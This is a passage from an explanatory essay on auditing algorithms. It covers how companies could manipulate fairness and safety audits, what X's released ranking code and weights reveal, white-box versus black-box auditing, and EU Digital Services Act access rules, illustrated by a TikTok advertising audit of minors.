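The company has to produce more answers than in an ordinary audit, but the auditor sees no more of them than usual. The computation is manageable because each lookup takes under four seconds, even in an eight-gigabyte database.

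The auditor also needs a few answers from an independent source, such as the company's public service, to check against the record. If the company has altered m of its n answers, the chance that k such checks expose at least one alteration is

1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

where q is the probability that the company fails to recognise a check. In an ordinary audit of 400 people, split equally between two groups, altering just two answers can hide one percentage point of the gap, so a few checks would probably miss it. If the company doesn't know which answers the auditor will read, it has to alter answers throughout the candidate set. It also has to overcorrect, in case the random subset happens to show a larger gap.

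The table gives the estimated chance of detection with 50 checks when a company tries to hide half of its gap.

| Predictions and groups compared | Ordinary audit | Hidden selection |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection remained very unlikely for hate speech because the gap was small and the smaller group made up only about 8% of the candidates, so the company needed to alter very few answers. The estimates also aren't guarantees, because Godinot and colleagues calculate how many alterations would be enough to pass with high probability but don't prove that the company would need that many.

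Some other proposals require more from the company. In *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), the company commits to a model and later proves that its answers to real queries kept the gap below a limit. This makes it much harder to show auditors one model and users another, but the company must help run the cryptography.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) describes a method in which the auditor asks for comparisons between members of different groups. The method can tolerate some false answers, provided the chance that the company corrupts any one part of an answer is below one half. A company that used a completely different model for the audit could easily break that condition.

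### A safety score that a new caption can't improve

A platform may also improve its score on a safety measure without making its feed safer. Suppose software rates how harmful each item looks on a scale from 0 to 1, and a platform passes an audit if the average rating of the items it shows is at most 0.20. The same harmful video might get a high rating with one caption and a low rating with another. The platform could then pass by favouring the version with the low rating, although users would see just as much harmful content.

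Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, propose grouping equivalent versions of an item and giving each version the highest rating in its group. Their example includes three harmful items, each with two versions:

| Harmful item | First version's rating | Second version's rating | Rating both versions receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
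| 3 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Let H be the share of harmful items in what the platform shows. Under the new rule, every harmful item has a rating of at least 0.85, so the average must be at least 0.85H. A platform that passes therefore has

H ≤ 0.20/0.85 ≈ 0.235

At most 23.5% of the items the system shows can be harmful. If the auditor rates each version separately, the lowest rating for a harmful item is 0.10, and the same calculation limits the harmful share to H ≤ 0.20/0.10 = 2.0. This limit is uninformative because a share can never exceed 1.

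Burnat and Davidson simulated a platform that chose the most engaging mix of items that would still pass. With separate ratings, everything it showed was harmful. With the highest rating in each group, the harmful share fell to 7.4%. This was well below the 23.5% limit because harmless items also had ratings above zero and used up part of the allowance. With the average rating in each group, the harmful share was 14.6%.

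The limit holds for every possible mix of the listed items, whatever the platform's motives, but it assumes that the auditor has grouped and labelled the items correctly. Even one wrong label can invalidate it, because the platform could concentrate on a harmful item that the auditor had labelled harmless. The software must also recognise at least one version of every harmful item. If the highest rating in one harmful group were 0.05, the limit would be 0.20/0.05 = 4, which again rules out nothing.

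All the experiments used invented ratings, so it isn't clear how often real detection software would meet these conditions. The method also doesn't cover new versions that the auditor hasn't listed. The auditor still has to know what the platform shows its users, so the platform could defeat this measure too by giving auditors a separate feed.

### How far the theorems apply to personalised feeds

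The result about a single interface holds almost unchanged whether the output is a yes-or-no answer or a list of 50 videos. If an acceptable feed exists, an operator could show it to auditors while giving users a different one.

To apply the random-sampling theorem to a feed, an auditor could ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether an account with a particular history gets a diet video among its first 50 items. Even 200 videos allow about 10⁹⁵ possible histories, so any audit would cover almost none of them. If the operator could give an unrelated answer for each history, the audit would place almost no limit on a later model's answers.

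Real recommender systems are unlikely to be that erratic. They learn patterns that apply to many users, so a model that gave completely different feeds to people with nearly identical histories would probably make poor recommendations. The theorem shows how little the answers prove by themselves, but it doesn't show that operators are likely to exploit this freedom. An auditor with good evidence about how the model works could reasonably conclude more from the same answers.

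In another respect, a feed is harder to audit than a classifier. Yan and Zhang's framework relies on the auditor repeating a query and noticing a changed answer. But a feed's answers change anyway as people post new videos, the operator retrains the model and chance affects the selection. A different result the following week wouldn't show that the operator had broken a promise, so the operator has some freedom to change its answers even for the histories that were audited.

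The hidden-selection method could work for feeds if the operator recorded its recommendations for a long list of artificial account histories. Godinot and colleagues expect the method to extend beyond yes-or-no answers wherever auditors can calculate how much one altered answer could affect the result. Auditors can calculate this for the share of diet videos in a set of recorded feeds. But a fixed list of histories does not capture how users respond to each new recommendation, and the auditor would also need evidence that the histories resembled those of real users.

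Even with these methods, an audit's results can become outdated, because a company can make harmful changes after the audit ends. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore call for continuous or adaptive auditing. Auditors could regularly compare a feed operator's answers with new donated data and use ordinary accounts to check the feed at times the operator can't predict.

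## What released code, legal access and sight of the model add

Reading an operator's code or running its model can help an auditor explain differences found in an audit of its outputs. X is the best example of how much code can add, because it has published parts of its recommender system since 2023 and added its ranking weights in August 2026. Outsiders can now see how much a predicted reply counts towards a post's score, but not how the live model predicts who will reply.

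In the European Union, regulators and approved researchers can also demand information that an operator has not volunteered.

### Tracing a feed back through X's code

Audits of source code are rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one study had inspected code directly, and it looked at news apps. They set out to do the same for the code that X published in September 2025, which runs to about 615,000 lines. Reading it from beginning to end would have been impractical, and would still have missed the settings that X keeps elsewhere. They worked backwards from the screen instead:

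1. List the components that X's help pages and staff describe as live or recently changed.
2. Start at the code that assembles the timeline and follow it to each component.
3. Check that the code for the current feed actually calls the component, and set it aside if not.
4. Trace every piece of information the component uses to whatever produces it.
5. Record how much of the component an outsider can inspect, and mark a "dead end" wherever the trail leaves the release.

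They used Anthropic's Claude models to help find definitions and follow references between files, and checked every claim about the code themselves.

The audit sorts components into four classes and found 13 dead ends.

| Class | What an outsider can see | Example | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The rule and its values | Removing posts more than 48 hours old | 0 |
| II | The rule, but not the values in use | The 30 ranking weights | 3 |
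| III | That the code asks another system for an answer | The model that predicts engagement | 6 |
| IV | Little more than a name | A table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds | 4 |

A component's class depends on how much of it X published, not on its importance, and the most important components are among the hardest to inspect. An outsider can completely reconstruct the 48-hour rule, but that rule only removes posts that are too old. The ranking model, which orders the remaining posts, isn't in the release.

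### How far the code explains one score

Bekavac and Mayer followed a single post through the system. The post was a reply by a user with a paid blue checkmark whom the viewer didn't follow. One of about 35 sources retrieves the reply, and filters check that it is recent and that the viewer hasn't seen it. Other services then attach information such as the author's checkmark. A model called Navi predicts 15 kinds of engagement, and the system multiplies each prediction by its ranking weight and adds up the results.

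The code then multiplies the result by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply:

final score = 0.75 × 0.75 × base score = 0.5625 × base score

Two default factors together multiply the score of a stranger's reply by 0.5625, a reduction of 44%, but X can replace both values when the system runs. The base score is a bigger problem, because Navi's predictions are missing and all 30 ranking weights default to zero. Anyone who ran the formula with its defaults would get a score of zero for every post, with or without the reduction.

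Even if X confirmed both factors, the reply wouldn't necessarily lose 44% of its audience, because its position also depends on the scores of competing posts. Suppose the factors reduce its score from 0.40 to 0.225. If the best competing post in a viewer's feed scores 0.20, the reply still comes first. If 50 posts score between 0.25 and 0.35, it falls from first place to fifty-first, and the viewer will probably never see it.

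The code can also add random variation to the weights, drawn separately for each user each day. This option is off by default. If X turned it on, two identical accounts could get different feeds because their weights differed, and an auditor who saw only the feeds might attribute the difference to their first few videos or posts.

### Labels, checkmarks and code that no longer runs

The 2025 release added a layer that uses Grok, X's large language model. When X turns it on, the layer attaches 13 pieces of information to each post, including whether Grok considers it spam, violent or low quality. Four filters can then remove posts. The filter code is easy to read, but the release doesn't define "spam" or any of the other labels. An auditor can see that the filters remove posts labelled as spam without knowing whether a charity's repeated appeals for donations would get that label.

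Publishing Grok's instructions and parameters would help auditors, but might not let them reproduce a past decision, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. X stores the first label Grok gives a post, so auditors would also need the stored labels.

One of the labels classifies posts as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label is used only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. No filter or ranking rule uses the label. The code can log how many posts of each kind a given user received, but this logging is off by default. The release therefore supports X's claim about ranking, but it can't show what unreleased systems might do with the counts.

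The effect of the blue checkmark has become harder to audit too. X's first release in 2023 multiplied the scores of authors with a paid checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else, and anyone could read those numbers. In the 2025 release, the explicit boosts no longer run, but the ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status as an input. Whether that status raises the score, lowers it or makes hardly any difference depends on parameters that X didn't publish.

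A reader who skipped the third step of the audit could easily have reported that the old rules still applied. X left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository after building a new one. Their files refer to 36 settings that the 2025 release doesn't define. The July 2023 version defined all 36, including those for filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who didn't check whether the current feed calls this code could accuse X of hiding the settings for a filter it no longer uses.

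This check covers only the connections between files in the release. On its servers, X could run an old pipeline that the published feed doesn't call, or switch off one that it does call. Bekavac and Mayer describe their findings as facts about the published code, not about what users saw.

### What X's 2026 releases changed

In January 2026, X published a separate, rewritten system that Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* reported that the ranking weights still seemed to be missing. In May, X added software for classifying posts and a small trained model that outsiders can run. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) describes the new design, in which a neural network called Phoenix uses a user's past behaviour to predict their response to each post. The system still combines these predictions in a weighted sum, but helloai's *X just open-sourced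 its algorithm again. This time it's one model* found that the file containing the weights was missing.

The weights finally appeared on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists them:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Quote | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
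| Press "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

The weights multiply the predicted probability that this viewer will take each action, and a report is on average more than 1,000 times less likely than a like. Some people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that a single report cancels 468 likes, a claim X corrected the next day. If the model predicts a 5% chance of a like and a 0.005% chance of a report, the possible like adds 0.025 to the score and the possible report subtracts about 0.012, roughly half as much.

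The weights also show that X's "Not interested" button could have a large effect on a post's score. If the predicted chance of a press rises from 0.1% to 1%, the score falls by 0.39. By comparison, a post the user was certain to like would gain only 0.5 from that prediction. But the weights don't show how many presses it takes to raise the prediction that much, or how quickly it falls again if the user starts watching the topic, because both depend on the model that makes the predictions.

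Newly published weights can also correct explanations based on older ones. Epstein and colleagues relied on the 2023 release, in which a reply weighed 27 times as much as a like, to suggest why X showed people posts that offended their values. In the August release a reply weighs 10 times as much, which still favours posts that people argue with, but less strongly. Neither release gives the ratio that X used in autumn 2024, when the researchers collected their data. The Knight Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted in 2023 that platforms change these weights often, and that Twitter had already updated the published file once.

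Several other rules are now visible. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow have their scores multiplied by 0.75, the same as the default in the 2025 release. If an author appears more than once, each further post gets a smaller multiplier, down to a minimum of 0.25. A separate rule can lift posts from accounts with few followers to around the fifteenth position. Some of that rule's settings vary between groups of users in X's experiments, so two people could get different treatment under the same published code.

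The released code includes a label for emergencies that puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed. But outsiders can't learn from the code alone when staff apply the label, or to which posts.

### What is still missing, and whether X runs this code

The August release largely resolves one of the 13 dead ends, the missing ranking weights, but for a newer system than the one Bekavac and Mayer audited. It doesn't provide everything needed to reproduce a feed. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the repository, lists omissions including the live model's parameters, the instructions for the classifiers, the advertising auction and some safety thresholds. The guide is a weak source for a complete inventory, but its list is consistent with what the earlier releases left out.

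X has also added a page called "Under the Hood", where people who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download summary statistics on labels applied to their account or posts, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Antipov reports that X began with a random group of eligible accounts. Users could learn from these statistics that a label may have limited their reach, which they couldn't establish from a drop in views alone, but they couldn't learn whether the label was right.

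Outsiders also have to trust that X runs the code it published. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Elon Musk promised in July 2026 to release all of X's code after a security review and to invite third parties to check that it matched the running system. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reports that unnamed researchers saw the August code before X published it, but reading the code would not have shown them whether X's servers run it.

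Auditors can partly test whether the published code matches the system X runs. The code removes posts more than 48 hours old before ranking, so researchers with donated feeds could look for ranked posts that were older. If they found many, and could rule out advertisements and other inserted items, the published code would have to be incomplete or out of date. If they found none, they would have confirmed one rule, but X could still be using different ranking weights.

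Code therefore makes audits of outputs more useful, because it gives auditors specific predictions to check. Bekavac and Mayer recommend combining the two. An audit of outputs might find that a feed favours posts by paying users, and the code might show that this could come from retrieval, the ranking model or a separate list of promoted creators. Researchers could then design an experiment to distinguish between these causes.

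### What an auditor could learn from the model itself

As operators replace hand-written rules with trained models, ranking depends more on the models' parameters and less on rules visible in the code. xAI says it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most simple rules from the new system. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted by Leibniz-HBI, argues that this makes the code less revealing than earlier versions. He says X would no longer need to write a preference for angry right-wing posts into its rules if the model had learned that anger keeps people on the platform. This is expert opinion, not a test result, but it shows why the absence of biased rules in the code doesn't rule out a biased feed.

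With the live model, an auditor could test this directly. They could take a user's history and a post, calculate the predictions, then change one input and calculate them again. For the blue checkmark, the effect would be

Δ = score with the checkmark − score without it

with the same user, the same post and the same history in both cases. Bekavac and Mayer suggest that researchers ask X for exactly this kind of comparison. Repeating it for thousands of users and posts would show whether the checkmark helps everyone a little or a few authors a lot.

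An auditor can't return a live account to an earlier state, but with a copy of the model they can give it the same history again and change only the last response. Phoenix is also built so that its predictions for one candidate post don't depend on the other candidates, so an auditor can test a post without recreating the posts it competed with. They would still need the rest of the system to work out where the post would appear.

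Having the model would also let auditors apply some of the theory. Phoenix finds posts from accounts a user doesn't follow by taking the inner product of a user vector with post vectors. An auditor with the post vectors could look for posts that no user vector could place among the few hundred retrieved, much as Dean and colleagues tested which films could rank first.

Changing inputs shows what affects a prediction, but not what the model has learned about a user along the way. Researchers can look for this in its internal numbers. A user's history becomes a long list of numbers, h, and a single number in the list may have no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that learns to rebuild the list from a large stock of patterns, using only a few at a time:

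h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, b is a constant, and each f measures how strongly its pattern is present. Most of the f's are zero for any one user. If pattern 7 is strong mainly in histories full of recipes, a researcher might name it "cooking".

That name is only a guess, and poor evidence about why someone got a post, until the researcher changes the pattern and looks at the effect. They could set f₇ to zero, let the model finish its calculation and compare the new predictions with the old ones. If cooking posts lose much of their score and other posts hardly change, the model was probably using the pattern to recommend cooking. If nothing changes, the pattern described the user but played no part in the recommendation. If football posts fall as well, "cooking" was too narrow a name.

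For X, outsiders can try such methods on a trained model, but it is much smaller than the live one. The version released in May has two layers and uses lists of 256 numbers. According to helloai, the production model has more layers and keeps learning, while the public copy is frozen. A bias in the small model would be a good reason to test the live feed for it, but the larger model may have learned something different. For the same reason, finding no bias in the small model would give X's users little reassurance.

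### Whether an auditor needs to see inside

Casper and colleagues (2024) argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. With white-box access, auditors can search more effectively for inputs that cause failures, study the model's internal workings and retrain it to see what else it can do. With documents and training data, they can examine development decisions and choose better tests. Auditors should also disclose what access they had, because finding no problems is much stronger evidence after a thorough inspection than after a few hundred queries.

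Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms through her own company, disagreed on her blog, mathbabe, in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She took the five limits of black-box audits that Casper and colleagues had listed and replied to each:

| Limit of black-box audits | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| They can miss unusual inputs, so they give a poor general understanding | She uses all the historical data she can get, which shows how the system treated real people |
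| They can't examine components separately | An auditor has to decide whether something is going wrong, not where |
| A system can pass a fairness test despite flawed reasoning | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
| Explanations obtained from outside are often unreliable | Explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense anyway |
| They offer little help with fixing problems | Fixing them is someone else's job, and combining the two creates a conflict of interest |

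O'Neil's argument is strong when the question is whether a system is harming people. In a case like YouTube's recommendations to Kyrgyz children, an auditor who insisted on finding the cause first could delay the remedy for years. Her point about conflicts of interest is also good, since someone paid to repair systems has a reason to look for faults they know how to repair.

But O'Neil is partly talking about a different kind of access from Casper and colleagues. She describes working with historical records that companies supply, sometimes because a regulator insists. A researcher with 20 TikTok accounts has no such records. Records of how a system treated all its users would count as outside-the-box access, or something close to it, under Casper and colleagues' definition. Her reply is therefore a better defence of audits that use the operator's data than of audits that rely on a handful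 of test accounts.

Her argument is weakest when an auditor has to rule something out. A system that has passed every test may still fail with users the tests didn't cover, and the theorems on manipulated audits show how little a set of answers can guarantee about a flexible model. Historical data can't include next month's users or the version of the model they will encounter. Inspecting the model wouldn't give a complete guarantee either, but it could rule out some causes. For example, a ranking model that never receives a user's stated age can't use it directly, though it may infer the user's age from other data.

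Explanations also matter for deciding who is responsible. Bekavac and Mayer point out that American and European law both protect platforms, to different degrees, from liability for what users post. That protection doesn't clearly extend to a platform's own design choices. A platform's responsibility may be limited if angry posts spread because many people wrote them, but the case against it is much stronger if they spread because it gave the people who wrote them a paid boost. An audit that finds only that angry posts are common can't distinguish between these causes.

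More recent work leaves the argument unsettled. *The DSA's Blind Spot* argues that reviewing documents and managers' assurances can't establish whether an adaptive system complies with the law, so auditors have to observe its behaviour over time. This supports O'Neil's focus on outcomes. Bekavac and Mayer want observations too, but also the code and settings needed to explain them. They acknowledge DeVrio and Widder's (2026) criticism that audits often document harms people already know about and leave the power to act with the audited company. That criticism applies to both approaches.

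### What European law lets outsiders demand

The law can require operators to disclose more than the code they choose to publish. The EU's Digital Services Act gives different people different rights to information, and its strictest duties apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The provisions below help people examine a recommender system, unlike Article 38, which helps users avoid one by giving them the option of a feed without profiling.

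| Provision | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|
| Article 27 | Platforms must explain their main recommendation parameters in plain language |
| Articles 34 and 35 | Very large platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from the design of their recommender systems |
| Article 37 | Very large platforms must undergo an independent audit every year |
| Article 40(3) | Regulators can require an explanation of a recommender system's design and logic |
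| Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers can obtain non-public data they need to study systemic risks |

Article 27 helps an ordinary user much more than an auditor. A platform could truthfully explain that it considers likes, replies and viewing time without giving any weights, and that explanation would remain true if the platform made replies ten times as important overnight.

The annual audits under Article 37 could go much further, but an analysis cited in *The DSA's Blind Spot* found that they relied mostly on methods developed for financial reporting and IT controls. These methods are better suited to checking, for example, whether a company has a procedure for assessing risks than to finding out what the feed shows a 16-year-old after a week of watching beauty videos, since this changes as both the user and the system learn.

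Vetted researchers may get more access to the system through Article 40(4), under detailed rules that have applied since October 2025. The article covers data needed to study systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights, elections or minors. It neither mentions nor excludes source code. Platforms will probably resist broad requests because of concerns about trade secrets and security. Publishing the exact threshold for spam, for example, would help spammers stay just below it.

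Even an incomplete code release can help researchers request specific data. A researcher who knew nothing about X's system might ask for "data about political bias" and end up in a long argument about what that means. After reading the code, the same researcher could ask for the production settings of the Grok filters, the definition of each label and a sample of labelled posts. Bekavac and Mayer turn each of their 13 dead ends into a similarly specific question. A regulator could also more easily judge whether X had good reason to refuse a narrow request than a demand for everything.

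The European Commission has already enforced parts of the law against X, fining it €120 million in December 2025. Bekavac and Mayer explain that the fine was for three breaches: the deceptive design of the blue checkmark, problems with X's advertising repository and failures to give researchers access to data. The Commission objected to the checkmark because it suggested X had verified an account when the owner had only bought a subscription.

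The fine didn't concern ranking, so it isn't evidence that X's algorithm broke the law. The decision also left open whether selling users a misleading sign of authenticity that increases their reach could do more harm than either problem alone. X's 2023 code included that boost. Finding out whether the current model has learned a similar one would require running the checkmark comparison on the live system.

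The breach over data access also matters for audits in general, because a right to request data is of little use to a researcher whose project ends before the platform complies. Until platforms reliably provide the data, researchers will often have to use simulated accounts to test whether platforms meet their legal duties, as they did before the law existed.

### Testing TikTok's advertising from outside

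*The DSA's Blind Spot* used simulated accounts to check whether TikTok followed Article 28(2) of the Digital Services Act, which bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty are minors. It also examined whether minors received other kinds of personalised promotion that the ban doesn't cover.

The researchers paired accounts registered as 16 or 17 years old with accounts registered as 20 or 21. The accounts in each pair had the same gender and interest, used the website through a German connection, and ran at the same time for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025. They watched, liked and saved videos that matched their interest and skipped the rest. The researchers dropped a pair interested in politics because their software struggled to classify its videos, which left beauty, fitness and gaming.

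The six remaining accounts received 7,095 videos in total. A model that could interpret images and text separated advertisements that TikTok was paid to show, which the law covers, from videos in which creators or brands promoted products without paying TikTok. Two researchers checked 113 of the classifications by hand and agreed with about 90% of them.

Under the Act, a TikTok video is an advertisement only if someone pays TikTok to promote it. If a cosmetics company pays an influencer to praise a lipstick but nobody pays TikTok, the video doesn't count. The researchers measured personalisation by comparing how often each minor's promotional videos matched that minor's interest with how often the other minors received videos on the same subject.

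| Minor's interest | Paid advertisements on that subject | The same, for the other minors | Other promotional videos on that subject | The same, for the other minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 1 of 21 | 2 of 7 | 136 of 148 | 5 of 89 |
| Fitness | 0 of 0 | 1 of 28 | 40 of 45 | 10 of 192 |
| Gaming | 3 of 7 | 2 of 21 | 41 of 44 | 0 of 193 |

The minors received only 28 paid advertisements, compared with more than 500 for the adults. The researchers found no consistent sign that TikTok had matched the minors' advertisements to their interests, and concluded that TikTok was complying with the ban. By contrast, around nine in ten of the other promotional videos matched the minors' interests. Most of these had no label identifying them as promotion, although TikTok gives creators a tool for adding one.

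The first conclusion is less certain than it sounds. The gaming account received a larger share of gaming advertisements than the other minors did, and the difference was statistically significant in the researchers' test. That test isn't very reliable with so few advertisements. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small numbers, gives a probability of about 8% that chance alone would produce a result at least this unusual. The data are therefore compatible with TikTok obeying the law, but a violation could easily have gone undetected.

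Among adults, 19% of the fitness account's paid advertisements were about fitness, against 9% for the other accounts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size among minors, the researchers would have needed about 170 advertisements in each group, even treating every advertisement as independent. Minors were shown few advertisements, which is reassuring in itself but makes the rule harder to test.

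The result for other promotional videos is much clearer, although its meaning is open to debate. The audit shows that a minor's inferred interests determine which promotions they see, whether or not TikTok treats those videos as promotions. It doesn't show that TikTok singles out promotional content for targeting, because TikTok recommended these as ordinary videos, and an account that keeps liking gaming videos would presumably get more gaming videos of every kind. The difference may not matter much to a 16-year-old who gets 136 beauty promotions in ten days.

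The researchers want EU law to define advertising by its commercial purpose instead of by who gets paid. They also want platforms to detect missing labels, and the annual audits to include tests like theirs. An outside audit could expose this gap in the law because the promotional videos appeared in the feeds. But a regulator trying to establish that TikTok never profiles minors for paid advertisements would do better to use its powers to check whether the advertising system receives minors' inferred interests at all.
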